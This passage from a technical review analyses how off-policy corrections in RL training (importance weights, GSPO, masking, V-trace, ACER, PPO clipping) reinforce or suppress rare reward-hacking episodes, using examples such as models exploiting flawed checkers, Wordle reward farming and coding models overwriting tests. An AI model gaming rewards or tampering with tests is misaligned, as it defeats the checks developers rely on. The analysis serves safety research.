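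To find rare exploits, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, on problems paired with exploit solutions, with no reasoning in between. When they then let the donor reason before answering, it still exploited the checker in about 34% of cases, and its intention to do so was generally explicit in its reasoning. They placed the opening words of this reasoning at the start of the subject's own reasoning and let the subject continue, a method they call reasoning interpolation. Because they never trained the donor's reasoning directly, they hoped it would still resemble the subject's.

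With π for the subject, μ for the donor and y for the borrowed opening, the estimated exploit rate is the average over attempts of

E × π(y)/μ(y)

where E is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. Only the opening needs a weight, because the subject writes the rest itself. EleutherAI compared the estimates with exploit rates measured by sampling the subject without any borrowed opening.

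| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The estimates at the first three checkpoints are two to five orders of magnitude too low. The first implies one exploit per 1.3 million batches of 256 responses, whereas the measured rate is one every 13 or 14 batches. From checkpoint 76 on, the estimates are too high by a factor of up to about four, and all three exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. This can happen because the weights in a finite sample need not average 1.

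The estimator is unbiased in theory, but a few very large weights determine most of the average, and most samples contain none of them, as with the batches from Log B. EleutherAI's early estimates were typically based on one to ten successful exploits.

### Longer openings and accidental exploits

A longer opening makes the subject more likely to exploit, but the subject is less likely to have written that opening itself. EleutherAI measured both effects at the first checkpoint and compared its donor with two other sources of openings: a fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B, which comes from a different model family, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was prompted to write reasoning that leads to the exploit. Each cell gives the opening's log-probability under the subject, followed by the share of attempts that ended in an exploit.

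| Source of the opening | 5 words | 10 words | 45 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor from the same model | −15.8; 4.1% | −30.9; 4.1% | −86.9; 13.1% | −145.9; 18.6% |
| Donor from another family | −44.5; 3.8% | −60.4; 1.0% | −147.8; 7.6% | −264.9; 3.8% |
| Prompted Claude | −28.8; 0.5% | −39.0; 0.5% | −127.3; 0.9% | −327.9; 0.9% |

A log-probability of −15.8 is about one in seven million, and −145.9 is about one in 10⁶³. The importance weight is larger than these numbers because it divides them by the donor's probability of the same words. Even so, the table shows that the choice of behavior policy matters within five words. At that length, the two donors elicit exploits about equally often, but the subject assigns the unrelated donor's words a probability lower by a factor of roughly three trillion.

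Using a related donor did not fix the early estimates, because the donor rarely sampled the kind of reasoning that led the subject to exploit. The researchers searched the reasoning behind the subject's unprompted exploits for words like "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word. At checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of 192 had none, and the first such word typically came 41% of the way through. The early exploits looked accidental, with ordinary reasoning that happened to produce code the checker wrongly accepted. The donor's openings were about exploiting from the start.

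If the subject were trained on the donor's episodes instead of being measured with them, the gradient would use the same weight but replace E with (R − b)∇log π. Exact weights would correctly reduce the contribution of the donor's deliberate exploits to almost nothing, because the subject would hardly ever produce them. The accidental exploits that the subject does produce would be nearly absent from the donor's log, so a finite batch would usually miss their contribution too. Without weights, the donor's deliberate reasoning would count in full, and the subject would learn to exploit through reasoning it had not been using.

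The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Using only the earliest checkpoints, EleutherAI fitted a slope for each exploit type and used it to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. By the second cutoff, the slopes ranked all six cases that passed 10% above all ten that did not. The test was easy because eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data. The method has also not yet been tried on a reinforcement learning run, where hacking and honest outcomes come from the same training data.

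### Exact ratios in a Wordle testbed

A language model can reach an exploit in more ways than anyone can list. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) avoids this problem by having a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, play Wordle with a fixed list of 156 words. A game lasts at most six guesses, and the probability of every guess is known exactly. The exploit again takes advantage of a flawed reward rather than tampering with it. The reward favors yellow tiles (right letter, wrong place) over green ones (right letter, right place), so a player can gain by collecting yellow tiles and delaying the solution.

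The log consists of 2,000 games by a policy trained to play well. The policy chose a word at random in 15% of its guesses, so every word had a probability of at least about 0.001. The experiment then tested how well this log could predict the scores of several other policies. A policy counted as a certified hacker if direct play showed that its flawed reward had gone up while its true score, which rewards solving quickly, had gone down.

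Seven attempts to produce a hacker with GRPO failed, so the author fine-tuned the model on games played by a scripted player that farmed yellow tiles. The mildest of the three hackers in the comparison solved 64.5% of its games, against 53.0% for the model it started from. But it took longer over them, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

| Policy | Effective sample size, share of the log | Flawed reward, measured | Flawed reward, estimated without normalizing |
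|---|---|---|---|
| Slight benign drift | 0.64 | 0.385 to 0.401 | 0.395 to 0.413 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, did not become a hacker | 0.48 | 0.382 | 0.398 |
| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 0.355 | 0.358 |
| Better on both scores | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.444 |
| Higher flawed reward, true score unchanged | 0.00 | 0.563 | 0.113 |
| Mild hacker | 0.00 | 0.524 | 0.194 |
| Lightly trained hacker | 0.00 | 0.443 | 0.415 |
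| Severe hacker | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.250 |

The effective sample size, the share of the log that still carries information after weighting, is 0.00 for every certified hacker. Because the value is rounded to two places, this means fewer than ten of the 2,000 games. A low value does not reliably indicate hacking. The policy that had honestly become much better at Wordle also fell below 0.05, the limit the author had set in advance for trusting an estimate. One policy with a value of 0.00 had once tested positive for hacking, but the author withdrew the label after two repetitions with a less noisy test found practically no change in its true score.

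Collapsed weights therefore indicate that a policy is far from the one that made the log, not that it tampers or games its reward. Weights that haven't collapsed don't rule out a rise in tampering either, because tampering can double without changing the weights much if the log already contains plenty of it. In the running example, a learner that tampers in 20% of episodes and trains on a log where the rate is 10% has an effective sample size of 90%.

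The author also tried to separate hacking from distance by comparing the mild hacker with a benign policy whose weights had a similar variance. Several of the six statistics computed from the weights, including effective sample size, distinguished the two policies. None passed a stricter test, set in advance, which required a statistic to track the gap between flawed reward and true score more closely than it tracked the variance of the weights. A simpler measure looked more promising. It was the share of guesses spent on words that the logging policy chose only through random exploration, which was 15% to 16% for the hackers and at most 5% for the benign policies. This measure would miss a hacker whose exploit used familiar words, and the author did not build one.

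The last column of the table is the relevant one for training. It weights each turn's reward by the product of the ratios up to that turn and, like exact importance weighting in a policy gradient, does not rescale the weights to average 1. For the mild hacker, this estimate recovers only 37% of the reward the policy earned. A learner that behaves like the mild hacker and trains on this log would usually get too small an update from its own exploit, and occasionally one that is far too large.

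These results come from one small model, one game, one flawed reward and a single seed for the estimates. The hackers learned from a scripted player all at once, whereas a policy that drifts into hacking through reinforcement learning might stay closer to the policy that produced a recent log. The games are also very short, at six moves, and longer episodes multiply more ratios together.

### One decisive token in a twenty-token exploit

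Most training systems for language models avoid multiplying ratios over a whole episode, and the alternatives treat an exploit very differently. For example, in a 20-token exploit whose only decisive token is the first, the learner might be a hundred times less likely than the behavior policy to write that token and equally likely to write each of the other 19. The first ratio is then 0.01 and the rest are 1.

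A whole-episode weight gives every token the product of the ratios, 0.01, while token weights give each token its own ratio. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), the Qwen team's variant of GRPO, gives every token the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 0.01^(1/20), or about 0.79. The table leaves out clipping and adds the opposite case, in which the learner is a hundred times more likely to start.

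| Weight | Learner less likely to start: first token | Other 19 | Learner more likely to start: first token | Other 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole episode | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| Token by token | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Length-normalized (GSPO) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Whole episode, masked above 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Token weights thus weaken the training to start the exploit, but they train the learner to finish it as if the learner had started it itself. A simplified exploit with two decisions, starting and finishing, shows how much this matters. As in Log A, the behavior policy starts the exploit in one episode out of ten and the learner in one out of a thousand. Once they have started, both finish one time in ten. A finished exploit earns a reward of 10, and everything else earns 1. If s is the learner's chance of starting and c is its chance of finishing once it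 has started, the expected reward is 1 + 9sc. The true gradient is 9cs(1 − s), or 0.0009, for starting and 9sc(1 − c), or 0.00081, for finishing.

Whole-episode weights recover both values on average. Token weights give the right value for starting but 0.081 for finishing, which is a hundred times too large, because they count the behavior policy's attempts in full. With token weights, a step size of 0.1 and no clipping, the learner would go from finishing 10% of its attempts to finishing 90% in about 300 steps. With the true gradient, and the learner's chance of starting held at one in a thousand, this would take about 30,000 steps.

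In an evaluation after those 300 steps, the learner would look almost unchanged, since it would still start the exploit in only about one episode in a thousand. The gradient toward starting would not have grown either, because the rewards in the log reflect how often the behavior policy finished. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem, which is that a token weight corrects for the choice of the next token but not for the text before it or the continuation after it. Once the learner generated its own episodes, starting would be rewarded nine times as often, and the gradient toward it would rise from 0.0009 to 0.0081.

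Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, propose weighting each token by the product of the ratios up to and including that token. Every token in the 20-token exploit then gets a weight of 0.01, so the learner gets no extra training on finishing the exploit. They prove that this weight gives an unbiased gradient, with less variance than the whole-episode weight, if each token has its own advantage, independent of what follows.

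Zhang and colleagues give every token the advantage of the complete response, as GRPO does, which matters if the decisive token comes late. If 19 ordinary tokens precede it, each has a weight of 1 and gets full credit for a reward that the learner would have reached from there a hundred times less often than the policy that generated the response. A whole-episode weight would give those tokens a weight of 0.01 too. Late decisive tokens are realistic, since EleutherAI's subject began to reason about exploits well into its traces.

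### GSPO and masked weights

Unlike token weights, GSPO gives every token of the same exploit, including the first, a weight of 0.79, which is 79 times the exact one. The learner is therefore taught both to start and to finish the exploit nearly as strongly as it would be without any correction. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the correction should apply to the whole response because the reward does. They normalize by length to keep a few tokens from changing the ratio too much and to make responses of different lengths comparable. As a result, the one decisive token in a rare exploit counts for less in a longer episode. At 500 tokens, the same exploit would have a weight of 0.99.

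GSPO's clipping partly makes up for this. The ratio barely moves from 1 when averaged over hundreds of tokens, so Zheng and colleagues clip it at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the token ratios in their GRPO runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a band of 0.2 copied into GSPO would clip almost no sequences, but would clip almost all of them if applied to the raw product of ratios.

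Like PPO's clipping, however, the rule clips a ratio below the band only when the advantage is negative. If the exploit was rewarded, its ratio of 0.79 is far below the band, but GSPO keeps the gradient and reinforces all 20 tokens. If a monitor caught the exploit and gave it a negative advantage, GSPO would drop the whole response, and the learner would not be pushed away from it. Token-level clipping would drop only the first token and still make the other 19 less likely.

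When the learner is a hundred times more likely than the sampling policy to start the exploit, GSPO's ratio is 1.26 and clipping removes a rewarded exploit from the update entirely. In a response longer than about 11,500 tokens, however, one decisive token with a ratio of 100 leaves the average inside the clipping band, and the exploit is reinforced with a weight of almost exactly 1.

Clipping also seems to matter more than the importance weight in ordinary training. Yao and colleagues ran a GSPO-style method on mathematics problems with and without the weight, and the reward curves mostly overlapped. They did not study exploits, where a few responses may have ratios much further from 1 than those in an average batch.

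Another approach keeps the whole-episode weight but masks, or discards, episodes whose weight is too large. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used such masks in *When Speed Kills Stability* to prevent training collapses, and report that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted a version based on the geometric mean. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) recommends masking over capping when episodes with large weights are likely to be garbage. Any of the usual limits, which lie between 2 and 10, would remove an exploit with a weight of 100. The learner would then get no reinforcement from the exploit if it had been rewarded, and no correction if it had been penalized. Adding a lower limit, such as 0.5, would also remove the exploit with a weight of 0.01.

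Masks on the full product cause what Li calls the length trap. If the learner gives each token 1.1 times the probability that the behavior policy gave it, the product is 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100. The mask can therefore remove a long exploit from training but keep a short one with the same difference per token.

*ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of GRPO with a mask that discards a response only if its advantage is negative and the learner has become much less likely to produce it. A rewarded exploit always passes this mask, and because the variant uses token weights, the exploit's continuation is trained at full strength. The mask discards a penalized exploit if the average log-ratio per token, 0.23 in the 20-token example, exceeds the chosen limit. On such data, the learner can learn to carry out an exploit from the episodes in which it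 succeeded while learning nothing from those in which it was caught.

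## V-trace in IMPALA: what truncated weights do to a tampering action

Truncation caps an importance weight that is too large, whereas masking discards the whole episode. With truncation, the learner therefore still gets some reinforcement from an exploit that the behavior policy rarely tried. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) introduced V-trace, the standard algorithm of this kind. Some later methods for language models, such as CISPO, cap token weights in a similar way. The experiments below used video games and simulated robots and were not designed to study tampering or flawed rewards, so this section uses the running example to show how truncation affects tampering.

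### Actors and a learner

In IMPALA, many actors play the game and a learner updates the policy. At the start of each trajectory, an actor copies the learner's latest parameters. It plays for a fixed number of steps (100 in the experiments on DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game tasks). It then sends the states, actions and rewards to the learner through a queue, along with the probabilities it gave to its actions.

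Because the actors and the learner do not wait for each other, the system can process 250,000 game frames per second, but the learner may have made several updates by the time it trains on a trajectory. The actor's copy of the policy is then the behavior policy μ, and the learner's current policy is π. The learner can use the stored probabilities to compute the ratio π/μ for every action.

### The V-trace target

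Besides the policy, IMPALA trains a critic. This is a function V(x) that predicts the reward still to come from state x, with each step of delay shrinking a reward by a factor γ. The critic supplies the baseline for the policy gradient, and it has to learn the value of π's behavior from μ's trajectories. V-trace computes the number toward which V(x_s) should move:

v_s = V(x_s) + Σ_t γ^(t−s) (c_s ⋯ c_{t−1}) ρ_t [r_t + γV(x_{t+1}) − V(x_t)]

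The sum runs over the steps of the trajectory from s onward. The square bracket is the surprise at step t, meaning the difference between what the critic predicted before the step and what it predicts afterwards, including the reward received. The two kinds of weight are truncated importance ratios:

ρ_t = min(ρ̄, π(a_t)/μ(a_t)) and c_t = min(c̄, π(a_t)/μ(a_t))

If π and μ are equal and the caps are at least 1, all the weights are 1, and v_s is the sum of discounted rewards plus the critic's prediction for what follows the last step.

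The cap ρ̄ determines which policy the critic ends up evaluating. Espeholt and colleagues prove that, for a critic that can store a separate value for every state, the predictions converge to the value of the policy

π_ρ̄(a) = min(ρ̄μ(a), π(a)) / Σ_b min(ρ̄μ(b), π(b))

With no cap on the importance weights, the critic evaluates the learner's policy π. As the cap ρ̄ approaches zero, the policy it evaluates approaches the behavior policy μ, and at ordinary settings that policy lies between the two. If π tampers 99% of the time and μ tampers 1% of the time, a cap of 1 makes the critic evaluate a policy that tampers half the time. The critic then predicts a reward of 5.5 where π would earn 9.91, and more data from the same μ does not correct this error.

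The cap c̄ affects how fast a late surprise reaches earlier states, but not the final predictions. Suppose the learner is ten times as likely as the actor to take one step and a tenth as likely to take the next. The product of the two ratios is 1, but capping each ratio at c̄ = 1 lowers it to 0.1, so only a tenth of a surprise after those two steps reaches the first state in one update. The rest arrives over later updates, through the corrected values of the states in between.

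The policy moves along

ρ_s ∇log π(a_s) [r_s + γv_{s+1} − V(x_s)]

This is the REINFORCE update with a truncated weight, a learned baseline and a corrected estimate of the later reward.

### A cap of 1 on the two logs

The running example has a single step, so only ρ̄ matters. With ρ̄ = 1, an action's frequency in the log times its truncated weight is μ × min(1, π/μ), which is the smaller of μ and π.

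In Log A, where the behavior policy tampers in 10% of episodes and the learner in 0.1%, the weight of a tampering episode is 0.01 and the cap leaves it alone. The cap only lowers the weight of an honest episode from 1.11 to 1. Tampering then counts with 0.001 and honest work with 0.9. The critic settles where the weighted surprises cancel:

0.001 (10 − V) + 0.9 (1 − V) = 0, so V = 0.91/0.901 = 1.01

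With this matching baseline, the average gradient is

0.001 × (10 − 1.01) × 0.999 + 0.9 × (1 − 1.01) × (−0.001) = 0.00899

The exact gradient is also 0.00899, and V-trace without a baseline gives 0.00909. Truncation therefore changes almost nothing in Log A. The small ratio already reduces the other policy's tampering to the learner's own rate.

In Log B, the learner tampers in 10% of episodes and the behavior policy in 0.1%. The cap cuts the weight of a tampering episode from 100 to 1, while an honest episode keeps its weight of 0.9. The smaller of the two probabilities is again 0.001 for tampering and 0.9 for honest work, so the critic again settles at 1.01. The gradient is

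0.001 × (10 − 1.01) × 0.9 + 0.9 × (1 − 1.01) × (−0.1) = 0.00899

The exact value is 0.81, so truncation shrinks the learner's gradient toward its own tampering by a factor of 90. The truncated gradient happens to equal the one Log B gives with no weights and a mean-reward baseline. Truncation would weaken a penalty by the same factor. If a monitor caught the tampering and it gave a reward of −10, the exact gradient away from tampering would be 0.99 and the V-trace gradient would be 0.011.

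Without a baseline, the sign changes:

0.001 × 10 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.009 − 0.09 = −0.081

The baseline matters here because truncation has upset a balance. Under exact weights the baseline makes no difference on average, because the pull of all the tampering episodes on the policy, before multiplying by reward, equals the pull of all the honest ones: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. With the cap, the pull of tampering falls to 0.0009 while that of honest work remains 0.09. Every honest episode pays 1, which without a baseline counts as a success, and the few tampering episodes no longer have enough weight to outvote them. For any constant baseline V, the gradient is

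−0.081 + 0.0891V

The gradient is negative for baselines below 0.91. A critic that starts near zero would therefore first push this learner away from tampering, and only later toward it. If the baseline were 1.9, the learner's true average reward, the gradient would be 0.088, ten times its value with V-trace's own baseline. An error of 0.1 in V-trace's baseline can double the gradient or cancel it. In Log A, the same error changes the gradient by about 0.1%.

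Individual batches show the same imbalance. Without a baseline, a batch of 256 episodes from Log B pushes the learner toward tampering only if it contains at least three tampering episodes, and only about one batch in 440 does.

A positive gradient of 0.009 still leads to tampering eventually. With a step size of 0.1, a matching baseline and a fixed log, the learner goes from tampering 10% of the time to 50% in about 2,400 steps, compared with about 15 under exact weights. By then it earns 5.5 per episode but the critic predicts only 1.02, so someone watching the critic's predictions for signs of an exploit would see almost nothing.

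In IMPALA, the log changes because the actors keep copying the learner. Once the learner tampers more, the actors do too, and the ratio falls back toward 1. Truncation therefore delays the reinforcement only while the data come from a policy that tampers less than the learner.

### Raising the cap, or letting it leak

Espeholt and colleagues tried caps of 1, 10 and 100. In Log B these would give very different gradients.

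| Cap ρ̄ | Tampering rate of the policy the critic evaluates | Critic's value | Gradient with matching baseline | Gradient without baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 1.01 | 0.009 | −0.081 |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.10 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A cap of 100 on the importance weights recovers the exact gradient, along with its noise. A cap of 1 scored highest on IMPALA's tasks, but it also most weakens the reinforcement of actions the actors rarely took.

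Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, made the strength of truncation something the agent adjusts during training. Their leaky V-trace uses the weight

α min(ρ̄, π/μ) + (1 − α) π/μ

so α = 1 is V-trace and α = 0 is full importance weighting. Small leaks matter when the ratio is large. With α = 0.99, the weight of a tampering episode in Log B is 1.99 and its gradient with a matching baseline is 0.018, twice that of V-trace. With α = 0.9, the weight is 10.9 and the gradient is 0.097. On Atari games, α stayed close to 1 early in training and fell toward the end, consistently across games. An agent tuned in this way would respond more strongly late in training to an exploit it had come to favor and its actors had not.

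### IMPALA's comparison of corrections

Espeholt and colleagues compared V-trace with simpler corrections on five DeepMind Lab tasks. The one-step variant multiplies each step's advantage by its truncated ratio but trains the critic without correction. In half the experiments, they widened the gap between π and μ by taking 50% of each batch from a replay buffer of 10,000 older trajectories. Both caps were 1, and the scores are final returns averaged over the three best of 24 hyperparameter settings.

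| Correction | Water maze | Keys and doors | Laser tag | Finding goals | Collecting fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-trace | 46.8 | 32.9 | 31.3 | 229.2 | 43.8 |
| One-step weights | 51.8 | 35.9 | 25.4 | 215.8 | 43.7 |
| No correction | 40.3 | 29.1 | 5.0 | 94.9 | 16.1 |
| V-trace, with replay | 47.1 | 35.8 | 34.5 | 250.8 | 46.9 |
| One-step weights, with replay | 54.7 | 34.4 | 26.4 | 204.8 | 41.6 |
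| No correction, with replay | 35.0 | 21.1 | 2.8 | 85.0 | 11.2 |

Leaving out the correction cut the score by more than half on three of the five tasks, even with only the ordinary lag between actors and learner. Adding replay lowered the uncorrected agent's scores on all five tasks and raised V-trace's. One-step weights did about as well as V-trace without replay, but worse on four tasks once replay made the data older. These 2018 results explain why truncated weights became standard, but they are average scores, which a rare action hardly affects.

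IMPALA also limits the size of rewards, which could matter more for the running example than V-trace does. In the single-task experiments, Espeholt and colleagues clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Honest work and tampering would then both get a reward of 1, so the reward would not favor tampering. For training on 30 tasks at once, they used a smooth function that turns rewards of 1 and 10 into 3.8 and 5.0. Neither method helps when tampering turns a failure with reward 0 into a success with reward 1, as it usually does when a coding model overwrites tests.

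### ACER returns the truncated part through a learned value

Two years before IMPALA, Wang, Bapst and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay*, had proposed a way to cap the weights without losing what the cap cuts off. Their algorithm, ACER, trains a critic that predicts a value Q(a) for every action, including actions absent from the log. Its update has two parts:

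min(c, ρ(a_t)) ∇log π(a_t) [Q_ret − V] + Σ_a π(a) max(0, 1 − c/ρ(a)) ∇log π(a) [Q(a) − V]

Here ρ is the full ratio π/μ, c is the cap, and Q_ret estimates the logged action's value using the rewards that followed it. The first part is a truncated importance-weighted gradient. The second part covers every action whose ratio exceeds the cap. It needs no logged examples of those actions, because it averages over the learner's own action probabilities and takes the values from the critic.

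With c = 1, an accurate critic and Log B, V is 1.9. Logged tampering episodes contribute 0.007 to the average gradient, logged honest episodes 0.081 and the correction term 0.722. These sum to 0.81, the exact gradient. About 89% of it comes from the correction term, which relies on the critic's estimate of tampering's value rather than on logged tampering episodes.

This makes the gradient toward tampering much steadier. Three quarters of the batches of 256 from Log B contain no tampering, and under ACER even those give a gradient of about 0.80. But this means that batches without tampering can reinforce it. If the developers repaired the environment so that tampering no longer raised the reward, the learner would still be pushed toward tampering until the critic learned the new value, which would be slow with one tampering episode in a thousand. Conversely, if the critic had never learned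 the reward for tampering and valued it at 1, like honest work, the correction term would be zero and the gradient would be 0.008.

Wang and colleagues used a cap of 10 on 57 Atari games. They tested the truncation and correction step by removing it on three simulated-robot tasks. Removing it made no difference for the fish and the two-legged walker. On the humanoid, which has 21 action dimensions and therefore more variable weights, only the agent with the step learned to stand up from kneeling. GRPO has no critic, so it cannot compute such a correction.

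### Replay shared between agents

IMPALA's actors are recent copies of the learner. Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay*, tested V-trace on data from policies that differ much more from the learner. They ran nine or ten agents in parallel with different hyperparameters, and all the agents added experience to one replay buffer and trained on samples from it. If one agent discovered an exploit, the others would train on its episodes too.

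They first argued that V-trace can settle on a wrong solution even with perfect knowledge of what each action is worth. Without a baseline, truncation has the same effect on the average gradient as multiplying the value of each action by

ω(a) = min(1, ρ̄μ(a)/π(a))

IMPALA gives an example with two actions worth 2 and 5. The behavior policy takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the learner takes each half the time, and the importance weights are capped at 1. In expectation, the cap scales the actions' values by 1 and 0.2, so the update treats them as worth 2 and 1 and moves the learner toward the worse action.

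As the learner takes the better action less often, ω for that action rises, and the two scaled values become equal when 5 × 0.1/π = 2. The learner therefore settles at π = 0.25, a 25% chance of taking the better action, which is still far from optimal. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the learner ends up always taking the worse action, but this holds only if the factors keep their starting values.

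For Log B, the same calculation gives 10 × 0.001/π = 1, so π = 0.01. Without a baseline, a learner that tampered 10% of the time would fall to 1% and stay there, even though tampering earns ten times the reward. For Log A, the solution is π = 1, so the learner would eventually tamper every time. The truncated update thus limits the tampering rate to the log's rate multiplied by the ratio of the two rewards.

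Subtracting V-trace's own baseline removes this failure in both examples, because the gradient toward the better action is then always positive. Schmitt and colleagues' agents did subtract a learned value, but they still learned much worse from replay alone than from a mixture of old and new data, so a missing baseline cannot be the whole explanation. Two other possible causes are a critic that evaluates the wrong policy and training on states that other policies visited.

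Their first remedy was to include some fresh episodes from the learner itself in every batch. In their experiments on DeepMind Lab, one fresh sample for every seven replayed ones was enough for stable training. In Log B without a baseline, fresh episodes reverse the sign of the gradient once they make up more than one eleventh of the data:

(1/11) × 0.81 − (10/11) × 0.081 = 0

At one in eight, the gradient is 0.030, and it stays positive however often the learner tampers, so the repair that lets V-trace learn the best action also lets it learn to tamper.

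When agents shared a replay buffer, they did worse than agents with no replay, even with fresh data mixed in. Raising ρ̄ to reduce the bias added noise, which made the results worse. A trust region worked better. It excludes a logged step if the policy that V-trace would evaluate in that state differs too much from π, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. With this filter and a shared buffer, the best agents reached a median of 448% of human performance on 57 Atari games.

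The divergence is about 0.000006 in Log A and 0.36 in Log B. Any threshold between those values would keep Log A, with its many tampering episodes at a weight of 0.01, and discard all of Log B. The learner would then get no reward or penalty signal about its own frequent tampering from agents that seldom tamper. The filter applies to the whole state regardless of which action the agent took, because selecting by action would introduce another bias.

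### States that only tampering reaches

Like token weights, all these methods correct for the choice of action in a state but not for how the agent reached that state. The policy therefore trains on the states μ visited, as often as μ visited them. If μ overwrote the tests in 10% of its runs, 10% of the training on later steps concerns what to do after the tests have been overwritten.

In the two-decision exploit from the comparison of token weights, μ starts the exploit a hundred times as often as the learner does. V-trace at first gives the same gradients as token weights. The gradient for starting the exploit is correct, but the gradient for finishing it is a hundred times too large, and truncation has no effect there because the ratio is already 1. If the learner instead starts the exploit a hundred times as often as μ, the gradient for finishing is a hundred times too small, and raising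 ρ̄ would not change that.

With plain token weights, the gradient toward starting did not grow until the learner generated new episodes. V-trace's critic partly accounts for the learner's progress at finishing. Once the learner finishes 90% of its attempts, while μ still finishes 10%, a critic with a cap of 1 evaluates a policy that finishes half of its attempts, and values the position after starting at 5.5 instead of 1.9. The gradient toward starting then grows from 0.0009 to 0.0045 before the learner generates any new episodes, though the true gradient would be 0.0081.

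Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021) prove in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* that the wrong state weights can also lead to a wrong final policy, using an example with three states, two of which look identical to the policy. The weights affect the solution when the same parameters have to serve several states. If the policy can represent the best action in every state separately, the weights affect only how fast the learner reaches the solution.

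A tampering version of their point could go as follows. Before submitting, a coding model can either submit at once or restore the original tests and recheck its work. It cannot tell whether the tests have been overwritten, perhaps because the edit is no longer in its context. With intact tests, submitting at once earns 0.5 on average and rechecking earns 1. With overwritten tests, submitting earns 10 and rechecking earns 1. Under Log A's frequencies, the advantage of submitting at once, averaged over μ's states, is

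0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

Submitting without checking averages 0.001 × 9 − 0.999 × 0.5, or −0.49, over the learner's own states. V-trace would still train the learner to do it, because it does well in a situation the learner almost never creates.

Emphatic weightings correct for this by giving each state a weight that depends on the path to it. The weight, called the follow-on trace, grows along a trajectory according to

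F_t = γ (π/μ)_{t−1} F_{t−1} + i_t

The ratio is for the previous action, and i_t is the interest the designer assigns to the current state. If only the start of an episode has interest, and γ is 1, F_t is the product of all the ratios so far. A state reached by tampering in Log A then has a weight of 0.01, and the advantage of submitting at once is −0.49, which is correct. Jiang, Zahavy and colleagues (2021), in *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set the interest to 1 everywhere, which treats every state that μ visits as one where the learner might have to take over. In the example, this adds the two sets of visits together and gives an advantage of −0.04, so the learner would still recheck, but by a small margin.

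Jiang and colleagues combined these weights with V-trace and other learning targets, and their best agent raised the median score on 57 Atari games from 403% to 497% of human performance. The weights bring back the large products that truncation was meant to avoid, so the researchers also capped the ratios inside the trace in most of their large experiments. In Log B, with interest in every state, the full trace gives the state after tampering a weight of 101, and a cap of 1 reduces it to 2. The cap therefore removes most of the correction when the learner tampers more often than the policy that produced the log.

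The trace also requires complete trajectories in order, so it can't be computed from a replay buffer that returns short fragments. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Expected Emphatic Traces for Deep RL*, therefore train a network to predict the average trace for each state. This works with fragments and can reduce the noise, provided the predictions are accurate enough. For a state that follows tampering in Log B, the network would have to learn a weight of about 100 from one episode in a thousand.

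## PPO clipping and CISPO: which rare actions keep their gradient

V-trace's cap leaves every logged action with some gradient, but PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO adopts, sets some gradients to zero. Whether a tampering episode loses its gradient under this rule depends on its importance ratio and on whether it was rewarded or penalized.

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to take many gradient steps on each batch of data, but doing this with plain policy gradients often changed the policy destructively. They compared several objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The importance-weighted objective without any restraint averaged −0.39. With clipping, the average was 0.76 when the width of the band, ε, was 0.1, 0.82 when it was 0.2, and 0.70 when it was 0.3.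 An ε of 0.2 became the usual default.

### Four cases for one tampering episode

Let r be the importance ratio π(a)/μ(a) and A the advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the band with the band's nearest edge. If the unclipped term is smaller, the gradient is r A ∇log π(a), the ordinary importance-weighted gradient. If the clipped term is smaller, the ratio is outside the band, so the term is constant and its gradient is zero.

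PPO uses the smaller of two terms, the ratio times the advantage A and the clipped ratio times A. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a tampering episode is rewarded, with A = 1. At a ratio of 0.01, the terms are 0.01 and 0.8, so PPO keeps the gradient with a weight of 0.01. At a ratio of 100, they are 100 and 1.2, so the gradient is zero. If the episode is penalized instead, with A = −1, the terms at a ratio of 0.01 are −0.01 and −0.8, so the gradient is zero. At a ratio of 100, they are −100 and −1.2, so PPO keeps the gradient with a weight of 100.

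| Tampering episode | Ratio 0.01 | Ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | weight 0.01 | no gradient |
| Penalized | no gradient | weight 100 |

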